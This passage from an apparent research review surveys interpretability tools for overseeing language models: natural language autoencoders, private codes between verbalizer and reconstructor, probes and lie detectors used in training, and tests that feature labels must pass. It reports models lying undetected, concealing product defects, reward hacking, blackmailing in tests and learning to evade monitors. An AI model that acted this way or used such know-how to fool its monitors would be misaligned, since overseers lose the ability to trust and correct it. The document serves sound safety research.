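An overseer could ask a model whether it thinks it is being tested, but a deceptive model might lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a verbalizer may report honestly even when the model it describes would not, because training rewards the verbalizer for putting as much of the activation as possible into words. If a suspicion of being tested takes up a noticeable part of the activation, leaving it out makes the reconstruction worse. The verbalizer also sees only one activation, so it has less material for new inferences than a model that rereads the whole conversation.

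This argument is reasonable for omissions but weaker for misleading words. The reward depends on whether the reconstructor can decode the description, and both models start as copies of the subject. If training has taught the subject euphemisms, such as "careful wording" for "concealment", the reconstructor can learn what they stand for, and the score won't drop. If the euphemisms were already present after the initial supervised training, the penalty for changing style would help preserve them.

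Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that even a complete encoding only lets the reconstructor identify which state the model is in, without establishing what that state does.

### Identifying and describing

Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two parts. The first part is that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second part wouldn't change the reconstruction score, and replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words shifted the reconstruction. Researchers could distinguish the two claims about what the model is doing by altering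 the activation and observing the model's behavior, but not by using the reconstruction score.

The tests on confabulation fit this view. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims from descriptions, removing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Removing a false claim also did more harm when its topic was related than when it was unrelated. Claims closer to the subject matter seem to raise the score more, and true claims do well partly because they tend to be close.

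Šekrst and Geld apply the same reasoning to evaluation awareness. The experiments show that some internal state differs between tests and real use. That state could be the model's belief that it is being tested, or a response to artificial prompts or to a benchmark's format. Making a prompt more realistic would change all three in the same way. They also point out that advice to confirm descriptions by other means is hardest to follow for hidden goals and strategic deception, because a model in real use has no planted answer to check them against.

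They don't conclude that NLAs are useless, but they want reports to separate the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that interprets it, and to mark interpretations as hypotheses until an experiment has tested them. An overseer could run such a test as in the rhyme experiment, by editing the interpretation, measuring whether the reconstruction changes, and steering the model with the difference. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score didn't support the interpretation.

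Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the distinction on an NLA for the open model Qwen2.5 7B. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild one activation, but an overseer has to choose between rival accounts of the same activation. Denamganaï therefore used the reconstructor as a stand-in for the overseer, turning each account into an activation and choosing the account whose result was closest to the real activation. This test favors the NLA, because the reconstructor is fitted to all of the verbalizer's habits and the comparison uses the real activation, which means little to a human reader.

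When the rival accounts described other conversations, the NLA's own account won all 320 comparisons. When the rival differed in a single claim, the NLA's account won only 60.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this result is consistent with chance. This is probably because two texts that differ in one claim are almost identical, so the reconstructor turns them into almost identical activations.

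Denamganaï had to assume the NLA's own description was true. Since NLAs confabulate, some of the claims were probably false before they were altered, and these cases would pull the result toward 50 percent. All of the claims were about the conversation itself, so anyone could check them by reading it. The experiment didn't test claims about the model's plans or motives. Denamganaï suggests adding a training objective that rewards descriptions for ruling out close but false alternatives.

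### Private codes

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined NLA descriptions one claim at a time. The method replaces one claim with a false alternative and measures how far the reconstruction score drops, where a score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the drop exceeds a threshold, the claim counts as grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it.

On a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B, the descriptions scored 0.84 overall, but only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The true figure is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. The score survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to reflect the gist of a text and not its details. Many of the details may not have been in the activation, since simple classifiers recovered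 specific facts from it much less accurately than the gist.

If neurons u and v made up the whole activation, a description that mentioned only audits would lead to a reconstruction of (1, 1) when the true activation was (1, 0), and the error would be obvious. In an activation with thousands of numbers, the same mistake would hardly affect the score, even though an overseer is often looking for a difference that small.

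Dingeto also found a different failure in artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. The verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the shop was closed" whenever an activation records that a customer paid in silver. The reconstructor learns to recover silver from that sentence, so the reconstruction is excellent even though the sentence is false.

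Codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. The share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80, so the reconstruction often relied on false statements. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. In the parts of the descriptions that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims remained grounded. The codes were therefore a convention between two models that had trained together.

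Nobody has found such codes in a released NLA. Anthropic's paraphrases caused little damage, and when Denamganaï had another model reword the descriptions, the loss was only 2.1 percent of the distance to a different conversation's description. But these tests would catch a code in the choice or order of words more easily than one in false statements. For example, a reconstructor might decode silver from "the shop was closed" and also from a fair paraphrase, "the store had shut". Some other evidence also suggests that Anthropic's NLAs don't use such codes heavily, since false claims did not become more common during training and mattered less to the reconstruction than true ones. Swapping in an independent reconstructor would be a more direct test.

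### Training the subject to be readable

Dingeto first tried to fix the verbalizer by rewarding it for grounded claims. The verbalizer learned to rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the measured reward, but an independent check found no more grounded claims than before. Training the subject model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions did worse. The two matched better because the training erased details from the activations that the reconstructions had missed.

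The remedy that worked was to train the subject model to keep chosen content easy to read. The method, RECAP, attaches simple classifiers to the subject's activations during training and adds their errors to the ordinary loss:

total loss = language loss + w × classifier loss

The classifiers have to predict known facts about the text, such as which words occurred recently. They read the activation directly, so there is no written description in which a code could develop. In the artificial scenes, separately trained classifiers could then read all of the chosen content, while the ordinary loss rose by only 0.001. New verbalizers described this content almost perfectly, and no codes appeared.

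The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on real text. After training with RECAP, 44 to 46 percent of the words that a new verbalizer reported were in the text, compared with about 6 percent without RECAP. A separate classifier was more reliable than the verbalizer, ranking a true claim above a false one 96.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.3 percent without RECAP. When Dingeto simulated an adversary that inserted falsehoods while keeping the reconstruction score high, the classifier still ranked the claims correctly 95 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent without RECAP.

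RECAP rewards a model for being readable, not for looking harmless, so it doesn't directly favor misleading activations. But it protects only content chosen in advance. For words outside the chosen set, the classifier did no better than it did without RECAP. The readability also faded within a few hundred steps of further training unless Dingeto kept the classifiers in place. A model can also store readable information without using it. Changing the chosen content in the activations barely affected the model's behavior, so a developer could be reading information that plays little part in the model's decisions.

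### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it may fill in what an activation leaves out. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) say it is contested whether such descriptions reflect the subject's internals or the describer's knowledge, citing studies by Li and colleagues and by Bauer and colleagues. According to Dingeto's summary of Li and colleagues' study, many of the tasks used to test verbalizers can be solved without the subject's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own tests, because a language model that only read the original text would probably score well on all of them.

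The strongest evidence that verbalizers do read activations comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used versions of four open models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. None of the prompts contained any of the three words. On identical text, the NLA named the secret word of the model it was reading at 12 to 25 percent of tokens, and another version's word at no more than 2.8 percent. The difference must therefore have come from the activations.

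Anthropic's test with the hidden motive supports this conclusion less strongly, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the misbehaving model. The researchers acknowledge that its weights therefore contained implicit knowledge of the documents that had taught the model about the scoring system's biases. When a description mentioned those biases, the information might have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own training. Either source would help an auditor find out what the model had learned, but only information from the activation would show what the model was representing at that moment.

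### Descriptions that can be checked

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to reduce confabulation by making the description easier to check. Their method, AVPO, trains a model to reconstruct the source text from an activation. A separate question-answering model then answers questions using only the reconstructed text. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can see whether the mistake was already in the reconstruction.

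For each activation, the first model writes eight versions of the text, and training rewards versions that help answer questions about the gist and the details and that contain the right names and numbers. If the source is about an awards ceremony in March 2002, a version with the wrong date or host loses reward. In the main test, AVPO's accuracy was up to 17.1 percentage points higher than the best existing method's on gist questions and up to 9.3 points higher on detail questions. That test included activation oracles but no NLA. The training also made the texts more repetitive. In the best versions, between about a quarter and a half of the outputs consisted largely of repeated phrases.

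AVPO's rewards compare the output with the source text, so they can penalize a false claim about what the model has read. An overseer who has the transcript can already check such claims. But a model's unstated plan isn't in the source text, so AVPO doesn't directly reward describing it correctly.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues avoid descriptions altogether. They train a model to write exemplars, which are new texts that should produce a given activation in the subject model. To check an exemplar, anyone can run the subject on it and compare the results:

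score = the highest cosine between v and the subject's activation at any token of the text

Here v is the target direction, and a cosine of 1 means two directions are identical. The subject model itself determines the reward, so there is no second trained model to share a code with. For activations from new text, a single exemplar reached an average cosine of 0.80 after a correction for what all activations have in common, while the best match in a corpus of 10 million tokens reached 0.60.

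A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output toward a concept. The table compares how often exemplars, NLA descriptions and corpus search results revealed the right concept on Qwen3.6-27B.

| Task | Exemplars | NLA | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a steering vector's concept | 95.8% | 92.8% | 61.4% |
| Name the unstated theme of a passage | 28.4% | 48.0% | 8.8% |
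| Name the unstated link in a factual question | 50.0% | 81.5% | 31.5% |

NLAs did better at naming things the model had inferred but not written, which is often what an overseer wants to know. But their descriptions were about four times as long, which gave them more chances to mention the right word.

Exemplars also have gaps. They failed to activate 6.5 percent of the SAE features tested, even after 64 attempts per feature. They also lacked variety, because training rewards only the single best-matching text. For neuron u, which fires equally on audits and grading, every exemplar might be about audits. Labels written from exemplars matched 38 percent of the passages on which a feature fired, compared with 71 percent for labels written from corpus examples. In tests with planted backdoors, the exemplars often mentioned the trigger when it was an ordinary topic, such as Norway, but never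 when it was a three-digit code.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues don't consider the method immune to gaming, since it could find degenerate text that happens to match the target direction. A successful exemplar proves that a certain text produces a certain activation, but somebody still has to interpret the text, and the exemplar doesn't show how the activation affects the model's output.

### Reading a later version of the model

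Developers keep training their models, so an overseer may have to use a verbalizer built for an earlier version. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how well Anthropic's released NLAs could reconstruct activations from fine-tuned copies of the models. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to conceal a secret word, the FVE rose by about 0.1. For Llama 3.3 70B with the same training, it fell by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts and by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret word. The NLA for the original Qwen model was unusable on a version trained on more than 5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

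In all four models tested, fine-tuning shifted activations roughly three to five times as much on prompts related to the new behavior as on neutral ones. An overseer who checks an old verbalizer on ordinary text may therefore get a good score even though the verbalizer works much worse where the model has changed most. A sudden drop in the FVE during use would be a warning sign, but a steady FVE offers limited reassurance because the score depends so little on specific claims.

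Old verbalizers can still be informative. Torrielli and colleagues found that they named the concealed word at 14 to 27 percent of tokens without retraining. An auditor can also save effort by describing only selected tokens. On three of four datasets, the researchers kept about 96 percent of the success rate while describing only 5 percent of the tokens, chosen mainly by their place in the conversation's format.

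Blasi Núñez and colleagues also had the NLA describe the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. This revealed the secret word for most of the models, even from tokens that came before the user's question. It worked less well for three models that had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice in a narrow area. On a scale from 1 to 5, an agent's account of what training had changed scored 2.67 with the NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle, 3.55 with the simpler method of Minder and colleagues, and 1.80 when the agent could only chat with the models. Because of its training, the NLA tended to start with the genre and format of a text, and the agent often mistook this for the main finding.

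Retraining the NLA for each new version would restore its accuracy but also bring back the risk of a model that labels itself. A frozen verbalizer avoids that risk and can't develop new codes with a reconstructor, but its readings become less reliable as the subject model changes. The secret-word models are also an easy test in one respect, because they were trained not to say the word but were never rewarded for keeping it out of their activations.

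## What happens when an internal signal is used to train the model?

In the few published experiments, training on an internal signal has sometimes improved a model's behavior and sometimes only made the signal less useful. An internal signal is any measurement of a model's activations, such as the strength of a labeled feature or the output of a probe. Training on such a signal is the most obvious way that labels could become misleading.

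### Where the pressure comes from

Training pushes a model to lower a detector's reading most directly when the reading is part of the loss or the reward, because the pressure then acts at every training step. The pressure is especially precise if gradients pass back through the detector, because they show how to change each activation to lower the reading. If the reading only adjusts the reward, training has to find useful changes to the activations by trial and error.

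Developers can also put indirect pressure on a model by keeping only the versions that the signal doesn't flag. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate versions have a hidden fault, and the signal flags 8 of them and no sound versions. Discarding the flagged versions cuts the share of faulty ones from 10 percent to about 2 percent (2 of 92), but the signal can't separate the remaining 2 from the 90 sound versions. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, warns that selecting against cheating that developers notice may favor cheating that they don't.

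A model that knew how an overseer read its internals might also change them strategically, even if training didn't reward it for doing so. Keeping the signal out of training wouldn't prevent that. Researchers have mostly studied direct training pressure, which they can switch on and off.

### Two solutions with the same reward

Suppose a developer is training a sales assistant that sometimes conceals product defects, and an internal signal fires when it does. The developer subtracts a penalty whenever the signal fires:

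total reward = task reward − penalty × signal

The signal is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. In this example, the task reward for an honest sale is 10 and the penalty is 5. The table shows the total when concealing a defect earns nothing extra, and when it earns an extra 2 because customers buy more.

| Behavior | Signal | Concealment earns nothing extra | Concealment earns 2 more |
|---|---|---|---|
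| Conceals defects | Fires | 5 | 7 |
| Discloses defects | Silent | 10 | 10 |
| Conceals defects | Silent | 10 | 12 |

In the first case, training does not favor disclosure over silent concealment. In the second, it favors silent concealment. Raising the penalty from 5 to 500 does not change the last two rows, because the penalty applies to neither of them.

Training against a monitor can make a model honest or teach it to evade the monitor, depending on which is easier to reach from the starting model. In some experiments, it has produced models that the monitor no longer catches. Developers would benefit more from knowing when training makes the model honest instead.

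### When a lie detector led to honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) set up an experiment that rewarded lying as long as it went undetected. They wrote about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

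Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on 5 percent of the examples, for which they assumed expensive, careful reviewers had identified the lies. The detector was a simple classifier that read a model's activations at the end of an answer. It then helped label the rest of the examples. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie that the detector caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2, because cheap reviewers would prefer the lie. Cundy and Gleave turned these scores into simulated preferences between answers, and used the preferences to train versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

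How often the trained model lied depended heavily on the detector's accuracy. With a training method that lets the model try out its own answers, more than 85 percent of answers were deceptive when the detector caught less than about 70 to 75 percent of lies. When it caught 95 percent, 8 percent of answers were lies. Raising the false alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 truthful answers to a still fairly low 1 in 100 increased the share of lies caught from about 68 to 91 percent.

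The points alone don't explain why a detector had to be so accurate. If it catches a share *d* of lies, and the model can't tell which ones, the average lie earns:

2 × (1 − d) − 1 × d = 2 − 3d

That is less than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever *d* is above one third. Indiscriminate lying should therefore have scored worse than telling the truth even with a detector that caught 57 percent of lies, yet 93 percent of answers were lies after training with such a detector. The model must have learned to favor lies the detector would miss.

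Cundy and Gleave also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), and the results show why exploration matters. DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and never tries out new answers. With realistic detectors, it kept deception below 25 percent, and the rate rose gradually rather than suddenly as the detector got worse. The researchers think the model learned how often reviewers preferred lies in general but mostly failed to learn which lies would get past the detector.

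Penalizing drift from the starting model also reduced deception. The exploring method subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient β times a measure of how far the model's answers have drifted from the starting model's. Deception fell toward zero as β rose when the detector caught about 70 percent of lies, but β mattered much less when it caught about 90 percent.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the starting model nearly always tells the truth but produces an undetectable lie with a small probability *q*. The lie earns 1 point more, and in the standard formula for this kind of training, the best strategy favors it only if:

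q > e^(−1/β)

For β = 0.1, this means a lie that the starting model tells at least once in about 22,000 answers. Halving β to 0.05 lowers that minimum frequency to once in about 485 million answers. In the experiment, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05.

The detector was sometimes still useful even when the model was deceptive. After training with the weaker detector, many lies scored just below the alarm threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms.

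The study used one dataset, fairly small models and simulated reviewers, so the exact thresholds probably won't hold elsewhere. The models were also already fairly honest before the training. Cundy and Gleave expect detectors to improve as models grow, but they also expect larger models to learn from fewer examples of undetected lies. They recommend using detectors that catch over 90 percent of lies, choosing training methods with little exploration, keeping the model close to an honest starting model, and running a separate monitor that training never uses.

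The experiment also provides little evidence about whether training against a model's own activations would lead it to rearrange its features. The detector always read the original model's activations, never those of the model in training, so rearranging its own features would not have helped the trained model.

### Rewarding features without spoiling them

Goodfire, the company behind the neuron descriptions with 95 percent accuracy, has used internal signals to reward good behavior. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to get the open model Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims. Checking long answers with a strong language model and web search is expensive, so they trained probes to predict the checker's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

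One pair of probes finds the factual claims in an answer and flags those that are probably false. The model then has to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. Another pair of probes scores the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for high scores. Using the expensive checker for the first 300 training steps would have cost an estimated $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

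The full system reduced false claims by 58 percent, but training the model accounts for only part of that. Ten percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted. Another 35 came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer, which led the model to make fewer false claims in the rest of it, and 13 came from resolving the flagged claims. The original model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections already reduced false claims by around 31 percent.

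The probes still worked after training. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations to pick the best of 32 attempted fixes, and the success rates were essentially the same as with the original model's activations. They also checked whether the model had become evasive, and found that it made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. However, they tested the probes on a single training run. The final grader was also the same model that had supplied the probes' training labels, though the researchers checked examples by hand as well.

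Prasad and colleagues mostly credit a frozen copy of the original model. During training, the probes read this copy's activations as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could not increase its reward just by changing its own activations. The reward also depended on whether the text was clear and on topic, which made it harder to score well with strange wording.

The choice of task probably helped too. The reward did not favor false claims over true ones, whereas Cundy and Gleave gave double the reward for an undetected lie. Prasad and colleagues say that learning the behavior was easier for their model than getting around the probe, and that further training might change this.

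A frozen copy can recognize a doubtful claim because the claim is in the text and the copy has its own knowledge of the subject. But if training gives the new model a hidden motive that leaves no trace in its answers, the copy can't detect it. Using a frozen copy protects the signal, but it also makes the signal less suitable for some of the problems overseers care about most.

### Training for readable reasoning

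Another approach is to reward a model for being informative instead of penalizing what a monitor finds. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An overseer can read this reasoning directly, but the text helps only if it reveals something about what the model will do.

For each prompt, the researchers sample several pieces of reasoning, each with its own answer. They then measure how much an answer depends on the reasoning that led to it:

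reward = ln(probability of the answer after its own reasoning) − ln(average probability of the answer after all the sampled reasoning)

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of three other samples. The average of the four probabilities is 0.35, and the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 whatever reasoning comes before it, the reward is zero. The reward is also divided by the answer's length. Averaged over many samples, the log ratio estimates the mutual information between reasoning and answer, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

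A model could raise this reward by using a private code, as a verbalizer and a reconstructor can. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalize the model if a given piece of reasoning starts leading to different answers than it did in the original model. For each prompt, they also give the most informative quarter of the samples the same reward, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones.

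The training doesn't use a monitor, which removes the tie in the sales example. Here, reasoning that reveals nothing about the answer scores zero rather than earning the full reward.

The researchers tested the method on models whose reasoning had become less informative. One was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model they had trained to reason more briefly. On difficult science questions, the method recovered 56 percent of the lost readability, as judged by another model, while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in length.

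Another was a coding model that cheated on 86 percent of its tasks. A monitor reading its reasoning caught only 1.4 percent of the cheating. After training, the model cheated on 27 percent of tasks and the monitor caught 37 percent of the cheating, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Without the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor caught 55 percent of the cheating, but false alarms reached 20 percent.

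The last was a customer-service model that had learned to deny product defects and had read documents describing how its reasoning was monitored. Its reasoning had become less open even though it wasn't rewarded for that, so keeping a monitor out of the reward isn't always enough to keep reasoning open. The method reduced denials from 56 to 25 percent of the cases with a defect, and the share of denials that the monitor detected rose from 40 to 93 percent.

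Anwar and colleagues' result on activations is the most relevant to feature labels. They applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model whose reasoning had not been degraded, and trained probes to predict from its activations whether it would answer safely. On three safety benchmarks, the probes' balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe answers equal weight, rose from 71 to 80 percent, from 74 to 77 percent and from 69 to 74 percent. So training for readable text didn't make these activations harder to read. Part of the gain may come from the text itself, because the model had just processed more informative reasoning when the probes read its activations.

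Anwar and colleagues say no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its reasoning. They haven't tested whether the gains survive later training or pressure from a monitor. The model's internals also contain much more than its written reasoning, and an objective like this one does not ensure that every feature has an accurate label.

### Should internal signals enter training at all?

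Many AI safety researchers think developers should never use interpretability tools to train models. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known versions of the argument. In 2022, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on such tools "the most forbidden technique". Mowshowitz argued that developers should train only on a model's output, because they need the tools to find out when the model misbehaves.

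The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* applies this to natural language autoencoders. They can serve as an audit because nobody rewards the subject model for how its activations translate into words. A developer who rewarded the model for harmless-looking descriptions would lose that advantage, even with good intentions.

Byrnes accepts the argument for ordinary language models but proposes an exception. People seem to feel rewarded when they merely believe that a distant friend is happy, so something in the brain must turn beliefs into rewards. Byrnes suggests that this can work because the reward changes what people want, while a separate process that improves predictions shapes what they believe, so the reward doesn't directly distort the beliefs it depends on. Language models don't separate the two as cleanly. Byrnes also concedes in a later note that if a plan happens to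 avoid the alarm, the reward would still reinforce it.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) makes the most ambitious case for using these signals. It proposes using automated feature labels to choose what a model learns from each training example. A model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang learns both the mathematics and the slang. Goodfire breaks the update into SAE features, reads their labels and tries to keep the mathematics while leaving out the slang.

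Goodfire acknowledges that the obvious approach, simply removing the "pirate" directions from the update, fails because the model learns to express the same concept another way. Training can therefore move a concept off its labeled features even when the model has no motive to hide it. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem by working with what training is meant to teach, and that training has not defeated these algorithms in the company's experiments so far.

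Wrong labels would also do more damage in such a system. Neuron *u* from the earlier example had the label "financial audits" but also responded to messages about grading. A developer who blocked changes to *u* to stop the model from learning about audits would also affect how the model behaves when it expects someone to grade it.

Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, sees the plan as an instance of the forbidden technique. Benson grants that choosing which parts of an update to apply differs from penalizing bad thoughts, but is unsure whether the difference is enough. To keep an independent test, Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. It admits that this is hypothetical and that tools built on the same assumptions might fail together.

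Caution is easier to justify for the most capable models, because a developer who makes the signal unreliable there may not find out. But a ban on training with internal signals is hard to justify for small research models. Developers already train on behavior, which is an imperfect proxy for what they want, and only experiments can show whether internal signals are a worse one. The evidence so far supports a narrower rule against rewarding a model directly for how its own activations look.

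### What the laboratories say they do

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that it does not train against monitoring of activations or chains of thought, with two exceptions, both involving written reasoning, not activations. It had filtered some training examples from earlier models with tools that had access to those models' reasoning, and a technical error had exposed reasoning to the reward code in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes.

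Anthropic also acknowledges that its monitors indirectly influence training, because it sometimes acts on what they find. It says it first looks for the underlying cause, rather than repeatedly adjusting the model until a monitor no longer detects a problem. For example, after models resorted to blackmail in tests, it spent several months developing new training data that was very different from those tests.

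The error in the reward code shows that having a policy doesn't ensure it is followed. The error had also affected two earlier models, and Redwood Research points out that Anthropic had exposed reasoning in other ways before. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most such mistakes would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. The same kind of mistake could make an activation monitor part of a reward.

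Redwood Research praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives two reasons to expect such reasoning to stay informative: the model has no penalty to avoid in its reasoning, and training favors reasoning that helps it reach a good answer.

Neither these disclosures nor the experiments show a production model gaming its feature labels. The experiments used research models and never rewarded a model for the written labels on its own features. The lack of a documented case is weak reassurance, because a developer would have to look for such gaming to find it.

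Even so, interest in internal signals during training is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to catch misbehavior as it happens in training and in use. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

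Developers can use an internal signal during training without penalizing the model based on it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing what the developer wanted. The company found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. It proposes using the probes to pause training and find the faulty tasks that reward cheating, then repairing those tasks before training continues.

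In the sales example, this would mean changing the task so that concealing a defect earns fewer than 10 points instead of 12. Concealment would then score lower than disclosure whether or not the signal fired, which no penalty on the signal could achieve. But developers can fix only the flawed tasks they find. If the probes miss a certain kind of cheating, the tasks that allow it stay in training and keep rewarding it.

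## What must automated labels withstand before an overseer can rely on them?

How reliable a label must be depends on how the overseer uses it. A wrong label wastes an investigator's time if it only suggests where to look, but it can lead to the release of a dangerous model if a developer cites it as evidence of safety. Nobody has yet shown that a published set of labels is reliable enough to serve as safety evidence, though the known failures of labels and attributions suggest what that would require.

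### Requirements that a label can fail

Each requirement in the table comes with a measurement and a result that should disqualify the label.

| Requirement | Measurement | Disqualifying failure |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts firing outside the labeling corpus | Detection on text from new sources, including near misses | The feature fires in a context that matters to the overseer and that the label doesn't mention |
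| It predicts what changing the feature does | Write down a prediction from the label, then strengthen the feature or switch it off | The effect differs from the prediction, or is no larger than a random feature's |
| It survives rewording | Share of rewordings on which the feature still fires, among those that leave the model's behavior unchanged | A new wording switches the feature off while the behavior continues |
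| It survives retraining | The same tests on the new version of the model, using text related to the new training | The old label no longer predicts the feature's firing or effect |
| It survives refitting the dictionary | Train several SAEs and compare what their labels report about the same text | One dictionary raises a concern that another misses |
| An unrelated labeler agrees | Labelers from two developers test each other's labels on new text | The two labels predict different activations |
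| It holds up on reserved tests | Tests that never influence training or the choice of a model | Scores rise on the tests in use but not on the reserved ones |

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a good design for testing when a feature fires. It takes the labeler's examples and the test examples from separate sets of articles, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. The test includes random passages on which the feature doesn't fire, and up to 50 harder ones on which it doesn't fire but another feature with a similar direction does. For the Colorado neuron, the harder passages might be about Utah.

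These near misses expose labels that are too broad. They would not help with neuron u, which has the label "financial audits" but also fires on messages about grading. To find that mistake, an overseer has to choose text about topics that worry them, rather than topics the label describes. They could write a few thousand passages about grading, concealment, blackmail and so on, and run them through the model. A single run records the activation of every feature, so checking more features requires no more runs. The overseer would then examine every feature that fires on passages its label gives no reason to expect. This would catch neuron u if somebody had thought to include messages about grading. Puri and colleagues point out that a label may cover unrelated topics as long as it covers all of them, so the corrected label could mention both audits and grading.

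A feature can also keep firing on new text while its effect on the model fades. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Some SAE features fired much more strongly when a particular name was the right answer. Switching one off reduced the model's preference for that name by 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.7 for the right name. With 15 of them switched off at once, the model was still right on 98 percent of prompts. The most selective features tended to have the weakest effects. When Munigety changed the names, the other content words or the phrasing, the effects weakened considerably, even where the features fired as before.

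GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards and the task is narrow, so these numbers probably won't carry over to other models and tasks. They are still a good reason to repeat the intervention test on unfamiliar text, where a feature may still fire but no longer have the same effect. A weak effect means the overseer can't rely on the feature to turn the behavior on or off, but the label may still be accurate, because other parts of the model may carry the same information. Munigety also recommends writing down what would count as success before running the experiment, since almost any text can seem to fit a vague label after the fact.

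The tests for rewording and retraining should focus on the hardest cases. A rewording test should search for a word that switches the feature off rather than try a few synonyms, because such a search could switch off about 90 percent of the features that Li and colleagues selected. Retraining changes activations most on text related to the new behavior, so an overseer should check the old labels on that text.

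Refitting the dictionary can also change which cases a feature covers. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) notes that larger SAEs reconstruct activations better and have more interpretable features, but also suffer from feature splitting and absorption. In splitting, a broad feature becomes several narrow ones. In absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of a broad feature's cases. For example, a feature labeled "lying" might stop firing on lies about money once the dictionary has a separate feature for financial fraud. Both labels would look sensible, but an overseer who watched only "lying" would miss those lies. It therefore makes more sense to compare the full sets of features that fire on a text in the old and new dictionaries than to match features one by one.

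*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* again has a useful design for the test with an unrelated labeler. Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B, which come from different developers, each wrote labels and then tested the other's. But if both models read the same excerpts, they will both label neuron u "financial audits". Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they read different excerpts, though it still wouldn't reveal anything that the dictionary leaves out.

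### Keeping some tests in reserve

A test stays informative for longer if developers use it only to accept or reject finished models than if they train against it. The blog post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a developer whose training ideas produce a misaligned model 90 percent of the time, and a test that is right 90 percent of the time. Of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, up from 10 percent before the test.

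If the developer instead trains every model until it passes, all 100 pass. In the worst case, where training teaches them only how to pass, 90 are still misaligned and the test has filtered out none of them. The even chance holds however many ideas the developer tries, as long as each is a new idea rather than an adjustment aimed at the test.

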